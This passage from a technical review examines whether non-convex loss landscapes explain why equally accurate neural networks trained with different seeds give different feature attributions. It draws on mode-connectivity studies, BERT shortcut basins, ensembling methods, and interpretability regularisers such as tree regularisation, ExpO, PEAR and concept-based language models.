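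A more serious problem is that the two kinds of model differ in much more than convexity. They also differ in *hypothesis class*, the family of functions a model can represent, which affects attributions by itself. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made identical predictions and found that they attributed importance to different features in more than a third of cases. Tree-based and linear models differed systematically under both SHAP and LIME. This doesn't show that some families are more consistent across seeds than others, but it does mean that comparing two families is a poor way to isolate the effect of one property of the loss.

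Training a support vector machine also involves much less randomness than training a neural network. A neural network trained twice with the same seed on the same hardware would have the same explanation both times, even though its loss is non-convex. Consistent explanations can therefore come from a lack of randomness as well as from a single minimum.

The machines' accuracy nevertheless varied, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or about 60 of the 10,000 test images. Fully converged machines trained on the same images should all have the same accuracy, so the runs apparently did not reach exactly the same solution. Their explanations were still hard to tell apart. This is some evidence that the explanations were stable, but it does not clearly show the effect of convexity.

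A better control would keep the architecture and training method the same. For example, one could freeze all but the last layer of a network, add a small penalty on the squared weights to make the problem strictly convex, and train that layer with many seeds. If the explanations agreed there but disagreed when the same seeds trained the whole network, the difference would have to come from training the other layers, which makes the loss non-convex. However, training those layers also gives the network more ways to fit the data.

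### Minima that differ only in numbering

Many minima of a neural network are copies of each other. Adding a second neuron to the one-neuron example gives

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x),$$

which can output 1 for both inputs. The weights (1, −1) do this perfectly, and so do (−1, 1). In the first network, neuron 1 responds to positive inputs and neuron 2 to negative ones, and in the second network they have swapped roles. Halfway between the two settings, at (0, 0), the network outputs 0 for everything and the error is 1. The loss is non-convex and has two separate minima, but the only difference between them is which neuron comes first.

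Any explanation that depends only on the function is the same for both networks. An analyst who interprets single neurons also finds the same two meanings, with the labels swapped. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a large network has a vast number of equally explainable minima. Counting minima is therefore almost useless for judging how much explanations can vary.

By contrast, no renumbering can turn one minimum of the one-neuron network into the other, because one network responds only to positive inputs and the other only to negative ones. To find out whether two trained networks differ by more than the numbering of their neurons, researchers match the neurons and then compare the networks again.

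### Paths between minima

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found curved paths between trained networks along which the loss stays nearly constant. Researchers had traditionally thought that different solutions lay in disconnected minima, as Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) recount in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*. That view comes from looking at the loss along straight lines between solutions.

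A landscape with two weights $a$ and $b$ shows how this can happen. The loss $(a^2 + b^2 - 1)^2$ is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1, so its minima form one ring-shaped valley. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) crosses the centre, where the loss is 1, so checking only that line would suggest two separate valleys. The loss is non-convex even though its minima are connected.

To find such a path in a real network, researchers can use a curve with one adjustable bend:

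$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\omega_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\,\omega_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Here $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the weights of the two trained networks, and $\theta$ is a third set of weights that the curve bends towards. The curve runs from the first network at $t = 0$ to the second at $t = 1$. A program repeatedly picks a random $t$, measures the loss of the network at that point and adjusts $\theta$ to lower it. In the ring example, setting $\theta$ to (0, 2) bends the curve around the centre, and the loss along it never exceeds 0.0625.

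Linear connectivity is a stricter condition, which requires the straight line itself to have low loss. The height of the barrier between two networks is

$$B(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\Big[L(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big].$$

If the two networks have losses of 0.2 and 0.3 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.75, the barrier is at least 0.5. A positive barrier violates the inequality that defines convexity, so it is direct evidence that the loss is not convex between those two networks.

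Frankle and colleagues (2020) connected this condition with performance. They retrained a pruned network, one with most of its weights removed, using different seeds. According to *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), the pruned networks performed as well as the full one only when separate runs ended up linearly connected.

### One connected set

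These paths are a problem for the common argument. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow et al., 2022) summarises theoretical work according to which the minima of a sufficiently large network form a single connected set. If there is only one valley, networks can't end up in separate ones by chance.

A third neuron is enough to produce this effect in the small example. With weights $(w_1, w_2, w_3)$, the error is zero whenever the positive weights add up to 1 and the negative weights add up to −1. One can therefore exchange the roles of the first two neurons in three steps, using the spare neuron as temporary storage:

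| Step | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Move the positive response from neuron 1 to neuron 3 | (1, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) |
| Move the negative response from neuron 2 to neuron 1 | (0, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Move the positive response from neuron 3 to neuron 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, 0) |

The error stays at zero along the whole path, although the straight line between the first and last settings passes through (0, 0, 0), where the error is 1. Large networks have many spare neurons, so they have many zero-error paths like this one.

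The objection is right about the word "separate", but it weakens the argument less than it seems to. Two points in one valley can have very different explanations, as the flat line of duplicate-feature models shows. Training also will not follow a path that researchers can find only with a special search, because gradient descent does not move along level ground. The seed matters if runs stop in different places, and experiments are needed to determine whether barriers help keep them there.

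### Barriers between networks that use different cues

Lubana and colleagues tested whether low-loss paths exist even between networks that rely on different parts of the input. They added a small box to photographs of ten kinds of object. The box's position depended on the object's class, so a network could identify the class from the box alone. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on ordinary photographs ignored it. When the researchers moved the box to a random place, the networks that relied on it misclassified many images, and the others performed as before.

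A low-loss curve with one bend connected the two kinds of network, but a straight line did not, even after the neurons were matched. A barrier therefore separated the networks in the strict sense, though both belonged to one connected set. Somewhere along the curve, the network must switch from using the box to using the object, yet the loss on images with the usual box stays low throughout.

The two kinds of network had different training data, so this result doesn't show that the seed decides which cue a network uses. Juneja and colleagues provide that evidence with copies of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of English text. Other researchers had trained the copies further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small output layer.

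All the copies did well on ordinary test data, but some tended to answer "yes" whenever both sentences contained the same words. They would answer, for example, that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge". Special test sentences reveal this shortcut. Juneja and colleagues took the five copies that did best on these sentences and the five that did worst, and measured the loss on straight lines between pairs of copies. Large barriers appeared only on lines that joined a copy from one group to a copy from the other.

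They then compared the full collection using a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any part of the line between two networks. Suppose the loss at five equally spaced points on the line is 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. There is no barrier between the two ends, because every point in the middle is lower. But the convexity gap is 0.1, because the loss rises by that much between the second and fourth points.

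Grouping the networks by this measure gave two clusters, which Juneja and colleagues call basins. They use the word for a region without internal barriers, rather than for a whole connected set. Networks in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters on a second task, recognising questions with the same meaning. On a third, judging grammar, only a few networks fell outside the main group.

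Differences in how the neurons are numbered are unlikely to have caused these barriers. All the copies began from the same BERT weights, and when Juneja and colleagues ran a program for matching neurons, it left every neuron where it was. They acknowledge that a better match may exist. A more important limitation is that the two clusters had similar but not equal accuracy on the ordinary test data.

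These results are the best evidence that non-convexity contributes to differences between seeds. Every copy had the same training data and loss, but the networks learned different strategies, with barriers between them. The differences required both these barriers and a gap in the training data, which contained too few sentences where the shortcut fails. The gap left both strategies open, and the barriers then kept networks with one strategy from drifting to the other.

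### Why a missing barrier proves little

Earlier studies of image classifiers mostly found that separately trained networks are linearly connected once their neurons are matched. Lubana and colleagues suggest this is because networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same simple cues. They conjecture that if a loss barrier remains after matching, the two networks must work differently. They prove this for a small network on simplified data, and their experiments on larger networks agree with it.

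Finding no loss barrier between two networks doesn't show that they have the same explanations. Lubana and colleagues point out that every point on the straight line between two solutions of a system of linear equations is also a solution. This is true of the duplicate-feature models, even though they rely on different features.

Networks can also differ within one of Juneja and colleagues' clusters. Copies near the edge of the structure-sensitive cluster behaved a little more like those in the other one. Between two copies that used the shortcut, the loss on the special sentences fell well below its value at either end, so the same basin contains networks that handle those sentences better than the ones training found. (The improvement in loss did not always bring higher accuracy.)

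Neither study applied an explanation method, so their evidence about explainability is indirect. If one network relies on a box and another on the object, faithful explanations of the two should differ in content, but they could be equally simple. The shortcut that compares only words might even be easier to describe than a strategy that depends on grammar. A more direct test would be to check for loss barriers between Jermyn and colleagues' readable and unreadable toy networks.

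### When training settles on a strategy

If barriers trap training runs, a network's strategy should become fixed at some point before training ends. Juneja and colleagues followed copies of BERT as they learned to recognise questions with the same meaning. Copies near the border between the two clusters sometimes moved towards the larger one. Copies near the middle of either cluster moved further in, so more training did not stop a network from using the shortcut once it was well inside that cluster. Juneja and colleagues suggest that researchers may be able to predict the final strategy early in training, which could help them detect or direct it.

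The learning rate also affects whether a network can abandon a strategy. Lubana and colleagues took networks that relied on the box and trained them further on images without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their starting point and kept using the box whenever it was present. With a large learning rate, they crossed a barrier and learned to ignore the box.

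This suggested a way to change a network's strategy deliberately. Lubana and colleagues added two terms to the loss. One rewards a barrier between the new weights and the old ones, and the other makes the network's internal response to a class similar with and without the box. They compared this method with ordinary further training at a medium learning rate, both with 2,500 clean images. The original training set had a box in 60% of its images.

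| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after the new method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual place for the class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the usual place, object from another class | 83.4% | 8.8% |

In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, so a high figure means the network follows the box and ignores the object. Two networks that differ by less than two points on clean images can therefore rely on almost completely different evidence. The method's success is due only partly to the barrier, because the second term directly discourages use of the box. Lubana and colleagues found that both terms were necessary.

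### Flat and sharp minima

The loss rises slowly around some minima and steeply around others, and many researchers have asked whether the flatter minima correspond to better networks. Flatness can't determine the explanation by itself, because the same function can lie at both flat and sharp minima. For example, the network $f(x) = abx$ returns its input unchanged both at $a = b = 1$ and at $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$. For the loss $(ab - 1)^2$, the curvature in the steepest direction at a minimum is $2(a^2 + b^2)$, which is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. The second minimum is about 50 times sharper, but the gradient of the output with respect to the input is 1 at both.

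Sharpness could still be a useful clue in practice if training tended to find good strategies in flat regions. Juneja and colleagues tested this on the copies of BERT and found that sharpness was a poor predictor of whether a network used the shortcut, while the network's cluster was a much better one. They measured behaviour on unusual sentences, not the quality of explanations. The inverted maps of the vision transformers trained with sharpness-aware minimisation are more relevant to explanations, but the preference for flat regions may not have caused them.

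### Averaging over the landscape

Ley and colleagues studied how explanations vary across the landscape on a larger scale. For each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their initial weights. They kept the order of the data fixed and did not use dropout or a penalty on the weights, so that no other factor would add to the variation or reduce it. They then tested whether averaging the outputs of several networks, which makes them an ensemble, would make explanations more consistent.

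They built the ensembles in four ways:

- averaging separately trained networks,
- adding small random changes to the weights of each network many times, and averaging all the altered versions,
- joining the networks in pairs by low-loss curves and averaging networks sampled along the curves, and
- sampling along the curves and also altering each sample.

Their strictest measure asks whether two explanations have the same five most important features, each with the same sign. The table shows how often this was true of SmoothGrad explanations when every ensemble started from four trained networks:

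| Dataset | Single networks | Plain average | Altered weights | Low-loss curves | Curves and altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 6% | 25% | 43% | 39% | 55% |
| German credit | 1% | 9% | 12% | 12% | 17% |
| Income | 29% | 48% | 54% | 53% | 61% |
| Credit card default | 0% | 4% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| Loan repayment | 57% | 75% | 76% | 82% | 83% |

The first column confirms how unstable the explanations of single networks can be. For home equity loans, two networks that differed only in their starting point had the same top five features, with the same signs, for about one applicant in 17. Across applicants, 65% of the top five features matched in both identity and sign, so most applicants would see a partly different list.

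We can infer little about the loss landscape from the gain produced by a plain average of the networks' outputs. The gradient of the average output is the average of the networks' gradients, so their individual deviations partly cancel. If the deviations are independent, averaging four networks halves the typical deviation. This cancellation would occur whatever made the networks differ, including flat directions in a convex loss.

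The gain from altering the weights is more interesting because it requires no second trained network. For home equity loans, adding noise to the first layer's biases 20 times and averaging the results raised the gentler measure from about 0.62 to 0.74 for plain gradients, while accuracy stayed about the same. Networks very close in weight space can therefore have noticeably different gradients, so some of the disagreement between seeds must come from local roughness rather than from which valley a run reached. Adding noise to later layers did not help significantly. Changing the first layer's biases has an effect similar to shifting the input, so the method may work for the same reason as SmoothGrad, though it also improved SmoothGrad explanations.

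Sampling along a low-loss curve also usually beat a plain average of the same number of trained networks, although with a version of SHAP on the German credit data, the curves gave 22% agreement and the plain average gave 27%. The usual gain suggests that explanations vary along a connected path of good solutions, since the extra samples would have added little if they had only repeated or mixed the explanations of the two endpoints. However, Ley and colleagues trained each pair of endpoints together with the curve between them, so the experiment doesn't test whether independently trained networks are connected.

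An ensemble's explanation is faithful to the ensemble, because the averaged model is the one that makes the decision. But if we average the explanations of many networks and deploy only one of those networks, the average may not be faithful to the deployed network. Bensmail warns that if the explanations fall into separate groups, their average can be a "ghost explanation" that matches no model.

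Explanations that agree more aren't necessarily better. When Ley and colleagues increased the noise in the weights beyond a certain level, accuracy fell, but the explanations sometimes kept getting more similar.

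## Training networks to be explainable at equal accuracy

If some equally accurate networks are easier to explain than others, a training method might be able to look for them. This was the hope behind Wu and colleagues' search for "more interpretable" minima, and several groups have since pursued it by adding a term to the training objective:

$$\min_W \; L(W) + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary task loss, $\Omega$ is high for networks that a chosen method explains badly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $\Omega$. Suppose network A has a loss of 0.30 and the decision tree that imitates it uses 40 tests per prediction, while network B has a loss of 0.31 and a tree that uses 10. If $\Omega$ is the number of tests and $\lambda = 0.001$, then $L + \lambda\Omega$ is 0.34 for A and 0.32 for B, so training favours B. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, it is 0.304 for A and 0.311 for B, so training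 favours A. If the two losses were equal, any positive $\lambda$ would favour B.

### Why a simpler model may exist

Training with a penalty can find an accurate, explainable network only if one exists. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain simple models.

Suppose, for example, that a hospital treats every patient whose risk score exceeds a threshold between 0 and 10. Complex models can use any threshold, such as 6.8314, while simple models can use only whole numbers. If every threshold from 6.3 to 7.6 is accurate enough, the Rashomon set includes the simple model with threshold 7, but if only those from 6.3 to 6.6 are, it includes no simple model. Every possible threshold is within 0.5 of a whole number, so any Rashomon set that extends at least 0.5 in both directions from some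 threshold must include a simple model.

The general result likewise requires that every complex model have a simple model within some distance $\delta$, and that the Rashomon set contain a ball of radius $\delta$. Semenova and colleagues also estimated the size of Rashomon sets on real tabular datasets by sampling decision trees. Simple and complex learning algorithms tended to be about equally accurate on datasets with large Rashomon sets.

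Both conditions are hard to check for neural networks. Many weight settings compute the same function, so a large low-loss region of weight space may contain few different functions. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent will find the simple model.

### Penalising large trees

In tree regularisation, Wu and colleagues set $\Omega$ to the size of the decision tree needed to imitate the network.

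1. Run the network on a set of training examples and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions, and prune branches that don't help on separate data.
3. Count the questions the tree asks about each example and take the average. If 60 of 100 patients need one question and the other 40 need three, the average path length is 1.8.
4. Train a small second network to estimate this path length from the first network's weights.
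5. Train the first network to reduce its task loss plus $\lambda$ times the estimate, and retrain the estimator from time to time.

The estimator is necessary because the tree's true path length has no useful gradient. A tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally changes it abruptly. The estimator learns from the main network's recent weights, random weights, and weights from separate training runs. In one timing test on speech data, the whole procedure took a little under twice as long as ordinary training.

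Wu and colleagues tested it on hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and clinic records of 53,236 patients with HIV. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows one outcome from each dataset, but the path lengths are totals over several outcomes because each network predicts them all together.

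| Model | AUC, ventilation (sepsis) | Total path length | AUC, death (HIV) | Total path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of 100 units, no penalty | 0.88 | 94 | 0.82 | 67 |
| Same, $\lambda = 70$ | 0.88 | 61 | 0.82 | 69 |
| Same, $\lambda = 300$ | 0.87 | 54 | 0.82 | 54 |
| Same, $\lambda = 2{,}000$ | 0.83 | 48 | 0.82 | 50 |
| Same, $\lambda = 5{,}000$ | 0.68 | 26 | 0.76 | 24 |
| Network of 5 units, no penalty | 0.88 | 45 | 0.68 | 58 |
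| Decision tree trained on the data | 0.85 | 76 | 0.76 | 62 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 32 | 0.70 | 39 |

On sepsis, the penalty reduced the path length by about a third without lowering the AUC. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy, and at $\lambda = 5{,}000$ the network was much worse than logistic regression, though the tree imitating logistic regression was only slightly larger than the network's. On HIV, the penalty reduced the path length by a quarter without lowering the AUC for death, but the AUC for therapy success fell from 0.72 to 0.66 at $\lambda = 2{,}000$.

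The results for the five-unit network weaken the case for using the penalty on the sepsis data. With ordinary training, this small network matched the large one's AUC for ventilation, and its tree was smaller than that of any penalised network with comparable accuracy. Choosing a smaller network would therefore have worked at least as well as the penalty here, though not on the HIV data, where the small network was far less accurate.

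### The same tree from different seeds

Wu and colleagues also retrained their networks to test whether the penalty makes explanations more stable. They used an artificial task in which the right answer is "yes" only if the first input is on and a hidden process is in its first state. With a strong penalty, seven of ten runs from different initial weights gave trees with exactly the same structure. The other three trees had a few extra branches but used the same features and splits. With a very weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.01$), the trees varied widely in shape and size.

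The strong penalty does not necessarily reduce accuracy on this task. In a network of 20 units, $\lambda = 7{,}000$ reduced the path length from 37 to 22, while the AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.94. But a simple rule had generated the labels, so a simple, accurate solution had to exist. The tree from one strongly penalised network recovered that rule almost exactly. For the sepsis data, Wu and colleagues report only that repeated runs gave nearly identical trees.

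Their later paper, *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019), is less positive about the original method's stability. It reports that repeated runs often found different minima, "making tree regularization unreliable". The estimator was sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The tree-fitting program also considered only a random sample of the features at each split, so it could return different trees for the same network. Fixing the program's random seed reduced the estimator's average squared error from 0.116 to 0.024, so some of the variation between runs had come from the explanation method.

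### Penalising a poor local fit

ExpO, a method from Plumb and colleagues, targets local explanations such as LIME's. During training, it samples points near an input, fits a linear model to the network's outputs at those points, and adds the squared error of that fit to the loss.

For example, the function $|x|$ sampled at −1, 0 and 1 has outputs of 1, 0 and 1, and the best-fitting line is flat at 2/3. The line's slope of zero implies that $x$ has no effect, though moving $x$ from 0 by 1 in either direction changes the output by 1. The average squared error is $(1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9)/3$, or about 0.22, so ExpO would push the network away from such a kink. A function that is straight over the same interval has an error of zero.

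Plumb and colleagues report that accuracy on unseen data rose slightly across their tasks, while the local explanations became more faithful and more stable. An early workshop version, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), reports that fidelity improved by at least 25% on several standard tabular datasets and a medical task, and that the stability of explanations for handwritten digits improved by orders of magnitude.

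### Penalising disagreement between methods

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, start from a practical complaint. Different attribution methods often rank features differently for the same network, and an analyst then has little basis for choosing between them. Their method, called PEAR, trains the network so that two methods agree:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\big]$$

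$E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two methods' scores for the same input, $p$ is the ordinary correlation between the scores, and $s$ is the correlation between their ranks. The two correlations can differ a lot. For example, the scores (10, 0.2, 0.1) and (10, 0.1, 0.2) have an ordinary correlation of almost 1, but their rank correlation is only 0.5 because the last two features swap places. Ranks jump when two features change order, so PEAR replaces the ranks with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can use.

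Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small networks on three tabular datasets, with a penalty for disagreement between plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. On California house prices with $\lambda = 0.5$, the two methods ordered 96% of feature pairs the same way, up from 87%. Agreement also rose between methods that the penalty didn't include, for example from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. The drop in accuracy, with $\mu = 0.75$, was as follows.

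| Dataset | Linear model | Network, no penalty | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| House prices | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

The moderate penalty barely lowered accuracy on one dataset and lowered it by between one and two points on the others. The linear model is an important comparison because anyone who needs an explainable model could use it instead. On house prices, the network's advantage over the linear model shrank from 3.3 points to 1.6. With the ordinary correlation alone ($\mu = 0$) and $\lambda = 0.5$, the network's accuracy on that dataset fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

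PEAR made the networks more nearly linear, but linearity alone does not seem to explain why their explanations agreed more. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained other networks with a penalty on large weights. Those networks also became more linear, but their explanations agreed hardly any better.

Attribution methods can disagree even about a linear model. For example, suppose the output is $3x_1 + x_2$, and an input has $x_1$ at 1 above its average and $x_2$ at 6 above. The gradients are 3 and 1, so $x_1$ ranks first, but the SHAP values are 3 and 6, so $x_2$ ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because gradients measure the effect of a small change in each feature, while SHAP values measure how much each feature moves the prediction from the average. Disagreement between methods is therefore not always a defect in the network that training should remove.

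### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used a strict constraint instead of a penalty. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero by keeping only the largest weights after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so an analyst has fewer paths to trace.

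"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" studies language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. It takes simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and removes parts of the model until only a small circuit that can do the task remains. In one model, the circuit for quotation marks uses one neuron that detects any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss.

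Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same ability. They also had difficulty keeping the circuits readable in models with more than some tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model that matches an ordinary one in loss is a different and much larger network, so comparing the two provides little evidence about how readable the solutions to a single training problem can be.

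### Language models built around named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from August 2026 by the company Guide Labs, describes a model with eight billion parameters called Steerling-8B. Just before its output layer, the model must rewrite its internal state $h$ as a sum of three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, such as sports or Mediterranean cuisine. The second, $\hat{u}$, is the same for concepts that the model finds itself and nobody has named. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so each possible next token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. A logit of 5 for "oven" might break down like this:

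| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Known concept "baking" | 3.0 |
| Known concept "weather" | −0.5 |
| Unknown concepts | 2.0 |
| Residual | 0.5 |

The training objective adds three terms to the usual language-modelling loss. The first trains the model to detect the known concepts in each passage, using labels from an automatic system with more than 33,000 concepts. The second trains the unknown concepts to represent what the known ones leave out, which shrinks the residual. The third penalizes the known and unknown parts for carrying the same information.

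The training method also makes input attributions easier to interpret. Steerling-8B is trained to fill in masked tokens, so many of its training inputs have tokens missing. Guide Labs can therefore use the mask as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. A model trained only to predict the next token has not been trained on blank inputs, so its response to one may be arbitrary.

The team measured how the concept module affects performance by training two kinds of language model at several sizes, with and without it. They report that the module shifted the relation between computation and loss by a small amount that stayed the same as scale increased. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explainability on performance, because the models also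 differ in training data and in how they generate text.

Larger training runs also improved both kinds of model on the team's measures of interpretability. Part of the improvement may come from a disadvantage of the smallest models. All the models used the same concept library, so the concept module made up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter core, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. The team acknowledges that this disadvantage probably makes the concept models' loss appear to fall faster with scale than it really does.

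### Meeting the penalty without a better explanation

A network can score well on $\Omega$ without becoming easier to understand, for example when the complexity moves to a part of the model that $\Omega$ doesn't measure. Wu and colleagues built a hybrid that adds the output of a penalised network to that of a hidden Markov model, which assigns each hour of a patient's stay to one of a fixed number of states. The hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 for ventilation with a total path length of only 28, while the network alone needed about 60. But the tree describes only the network's share of the prediction. With the strongest penalty, the path length was zero and the AUC was still 0.83, because the predictions then depended entirely on the hidden Markov model, whose 50 states also need to be explained.

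Trees fitted to the medical data can also miss rare behaviour, because Wu and colleagues required every final branch to cover at least 1,000 training examples. If a network treated 200 training examples in some odd way, the tree couldn't give them a separate branch, and the penalty wouldn't reflect how the network treated them.

The Guide Labs paper discusses two similar weaknesses of the concept model. The residual could account for most of the prediction, which would leave the breakdown exact but useless. A concept could also encode more than its name suggests, such as a "sports" direction that also encodes a person's gender. The team measures the first problem by the share of each logit that comes from concepts instead of the residual. In the "oven" example, the known concepts contribute a total of 2.5, the unknown ones 2.0 and the residual 0.5, so the share is 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. But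 only 50% comes from concepts with names, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the prediction.

The logit shift that Srinivas and Fleuret describe creates a loophole in PEAR's penalty. Suppose a network adds $1000x_1$ to the logits of both classes, which leaves the task loss unchanged. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients would then both rank $x_1$ as the most important input, and their attributions would agree almost perfectly, although $x_1$ may have no effect on the prediction.

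Schwarzschild and colleagues checked for failures of this kind by adding as many random, useless features to the data as there were real ones. They counted how often an explanation ranked at least one useless feature in its top five. Random rankings would have done so more than 98% of the time.

| Dataset and method | No penalty | $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, LIME | 11.8% | 9.1% |
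| Electricity, SHAP | 16.0% | 9.5% |
| Bank marketing, SmoothGrad | 43.1% | 0.1% |
| House prices, LIME | 22.6% | 21.2% |
| House prices, SHAP | 8.7% | 20.4% |

The penalised networks did better in most cases, so they had not generally exploited the loophole with useless features, but on house prices SHAP's error rate more than doubled. The test also can't detect an explanation that exaggerates one real feature and understates another. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test the explanations on people, and they say it is not yet known whether people would judge the penalised models to be better.

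Plumb and colleagues ran a user study and concluded that better fidelity and stability made the explanations more useful. Most participants who preferred the ExpO network said that its explanations predicted changes in the output better. One wrote that the ordinary network's explanations "seemed completely unrelated to how the price actually changed". Most of those who preferred the ordinary network cared more about reaching the exercise's goal quickly. This study is the most direct evidence that any of these penalties benefits people.

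The evidence from people on tree regularisation is informal. A sepsis specialist found the ventilation tree sensible because it used breathing measures such as respiratory rate and blood oxygen. The specialist also found it strange that the tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. The trees' predictions matched those of their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the outcome. Wu and colleagues don't want a perfect match, because they hope the network will do better than the tree on difficult patients, but this also makes the tree least reliable as an explanation for those patients.

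Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by fixing everything outside a circuit at its average activation and confirming that the circuit could still do the task. The Guide Labs team ran a human study to test whether the concept names are meaningful, and used another language model to judge whether each concept's direction in Steerling-8B favours suitable words. The human study concerns the library of names, which predates the model, so it can't rule out hidden information in the model's own concepts.

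### What a successful penalty proves

A penalty that works shows that an explainable network of about the same accuracy exists. It doesn't show that ordinary training would ever reach it, because the penalty changes the loss landscape. The model with two identical features makes the difference clear. Its task loss is proportional to $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$, and gradient descent from small initial weights ends near (0.5, 0.5). Suppose an analyst prefers explanations with only one feature and adds the penalty $\lambda w_1^2w_2^2$:

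| Weights | Task loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | $\lambda/16$ |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, training ends at (1, 0) or (0, 1), each of which fits the data perfectly using one feature. These solutions also exist without the penalty, but training from small weights would almost never reach them.

The penalty has also made a convex problem non-convex. The problem now has two separate minima, and which feature appears in the explanation depends on chance. Each network is simpler to explain, but the explanations differ more between runs. In contrast, Wu and colleagues' ten trees became more alike, so a penalty can either increase or reduce explanation multiplicity.

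Networks with equal test accuracy can still sit at different depths in the original loss landscape. ExpO slightly raised accuracy, which suggests that some ordinary networks had fitted noise in the training data. Such a network can have a lower training loss than the explainable one and still be no better on new examples. Researchers could test whether an explainable network is also at a minimum of the original loss by removing the penalty late in training and checking whether the network stays explainable. Jermyn and colleagues came closer to this test in their experiment with negative starting biases, where they switched off their extra term halfway through training.

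### When no simple solution is accurate

Wu and colleagues concede that some tasks may have no solution that is both simple and accurate. For example, a doctor wouldn't expect one short list of questions to cover every patient in intensive care.

In Wu and colleagues' method, experts first divide the inputs into regions they already find meaningful, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and the penalty then requires a small decision tree in each region. Adding up the path lengths of all the regions works badly, because training can reduce the sum by giving everyone in an easy region the same answer. Penalising only the region with the longest paths avoids this, but training took about nine times as long, apparently because the longest paths kept switching between two regions. Wu and colleagues therefore chose to penalise the few regions with the longest paths at once.

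They tried this on an artificial task whose true boundary consists of five rectangles, some shifted up and some down. The training set had only 250 points, some with wrong labels.

| Training | Accuracy | Average path length per region |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Regional trees, sum penalised | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Regional trees, worst few penalised | 93.1% | 8.2 |

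The single tree was the simplest but did not capture the pattern of the rectangles. The regional trees were slightly larger and much more accurate, partly because the division into regions provided useful information about the task during training.

On the intensive-care and HIV data, training with the regional penalty produced more networks that were both accurate and simple within each region than training with the single-tree penalty. Under the single-tree penalty, some networks stayed almost as complex as unpenalised ones, and a few ended up with long paths and low accuracy. Wu and colleagues think this penalty's strict constraint made training difficult. So when a penalty fails to produce a simple, accurate network, one may still exist that training didn't find.

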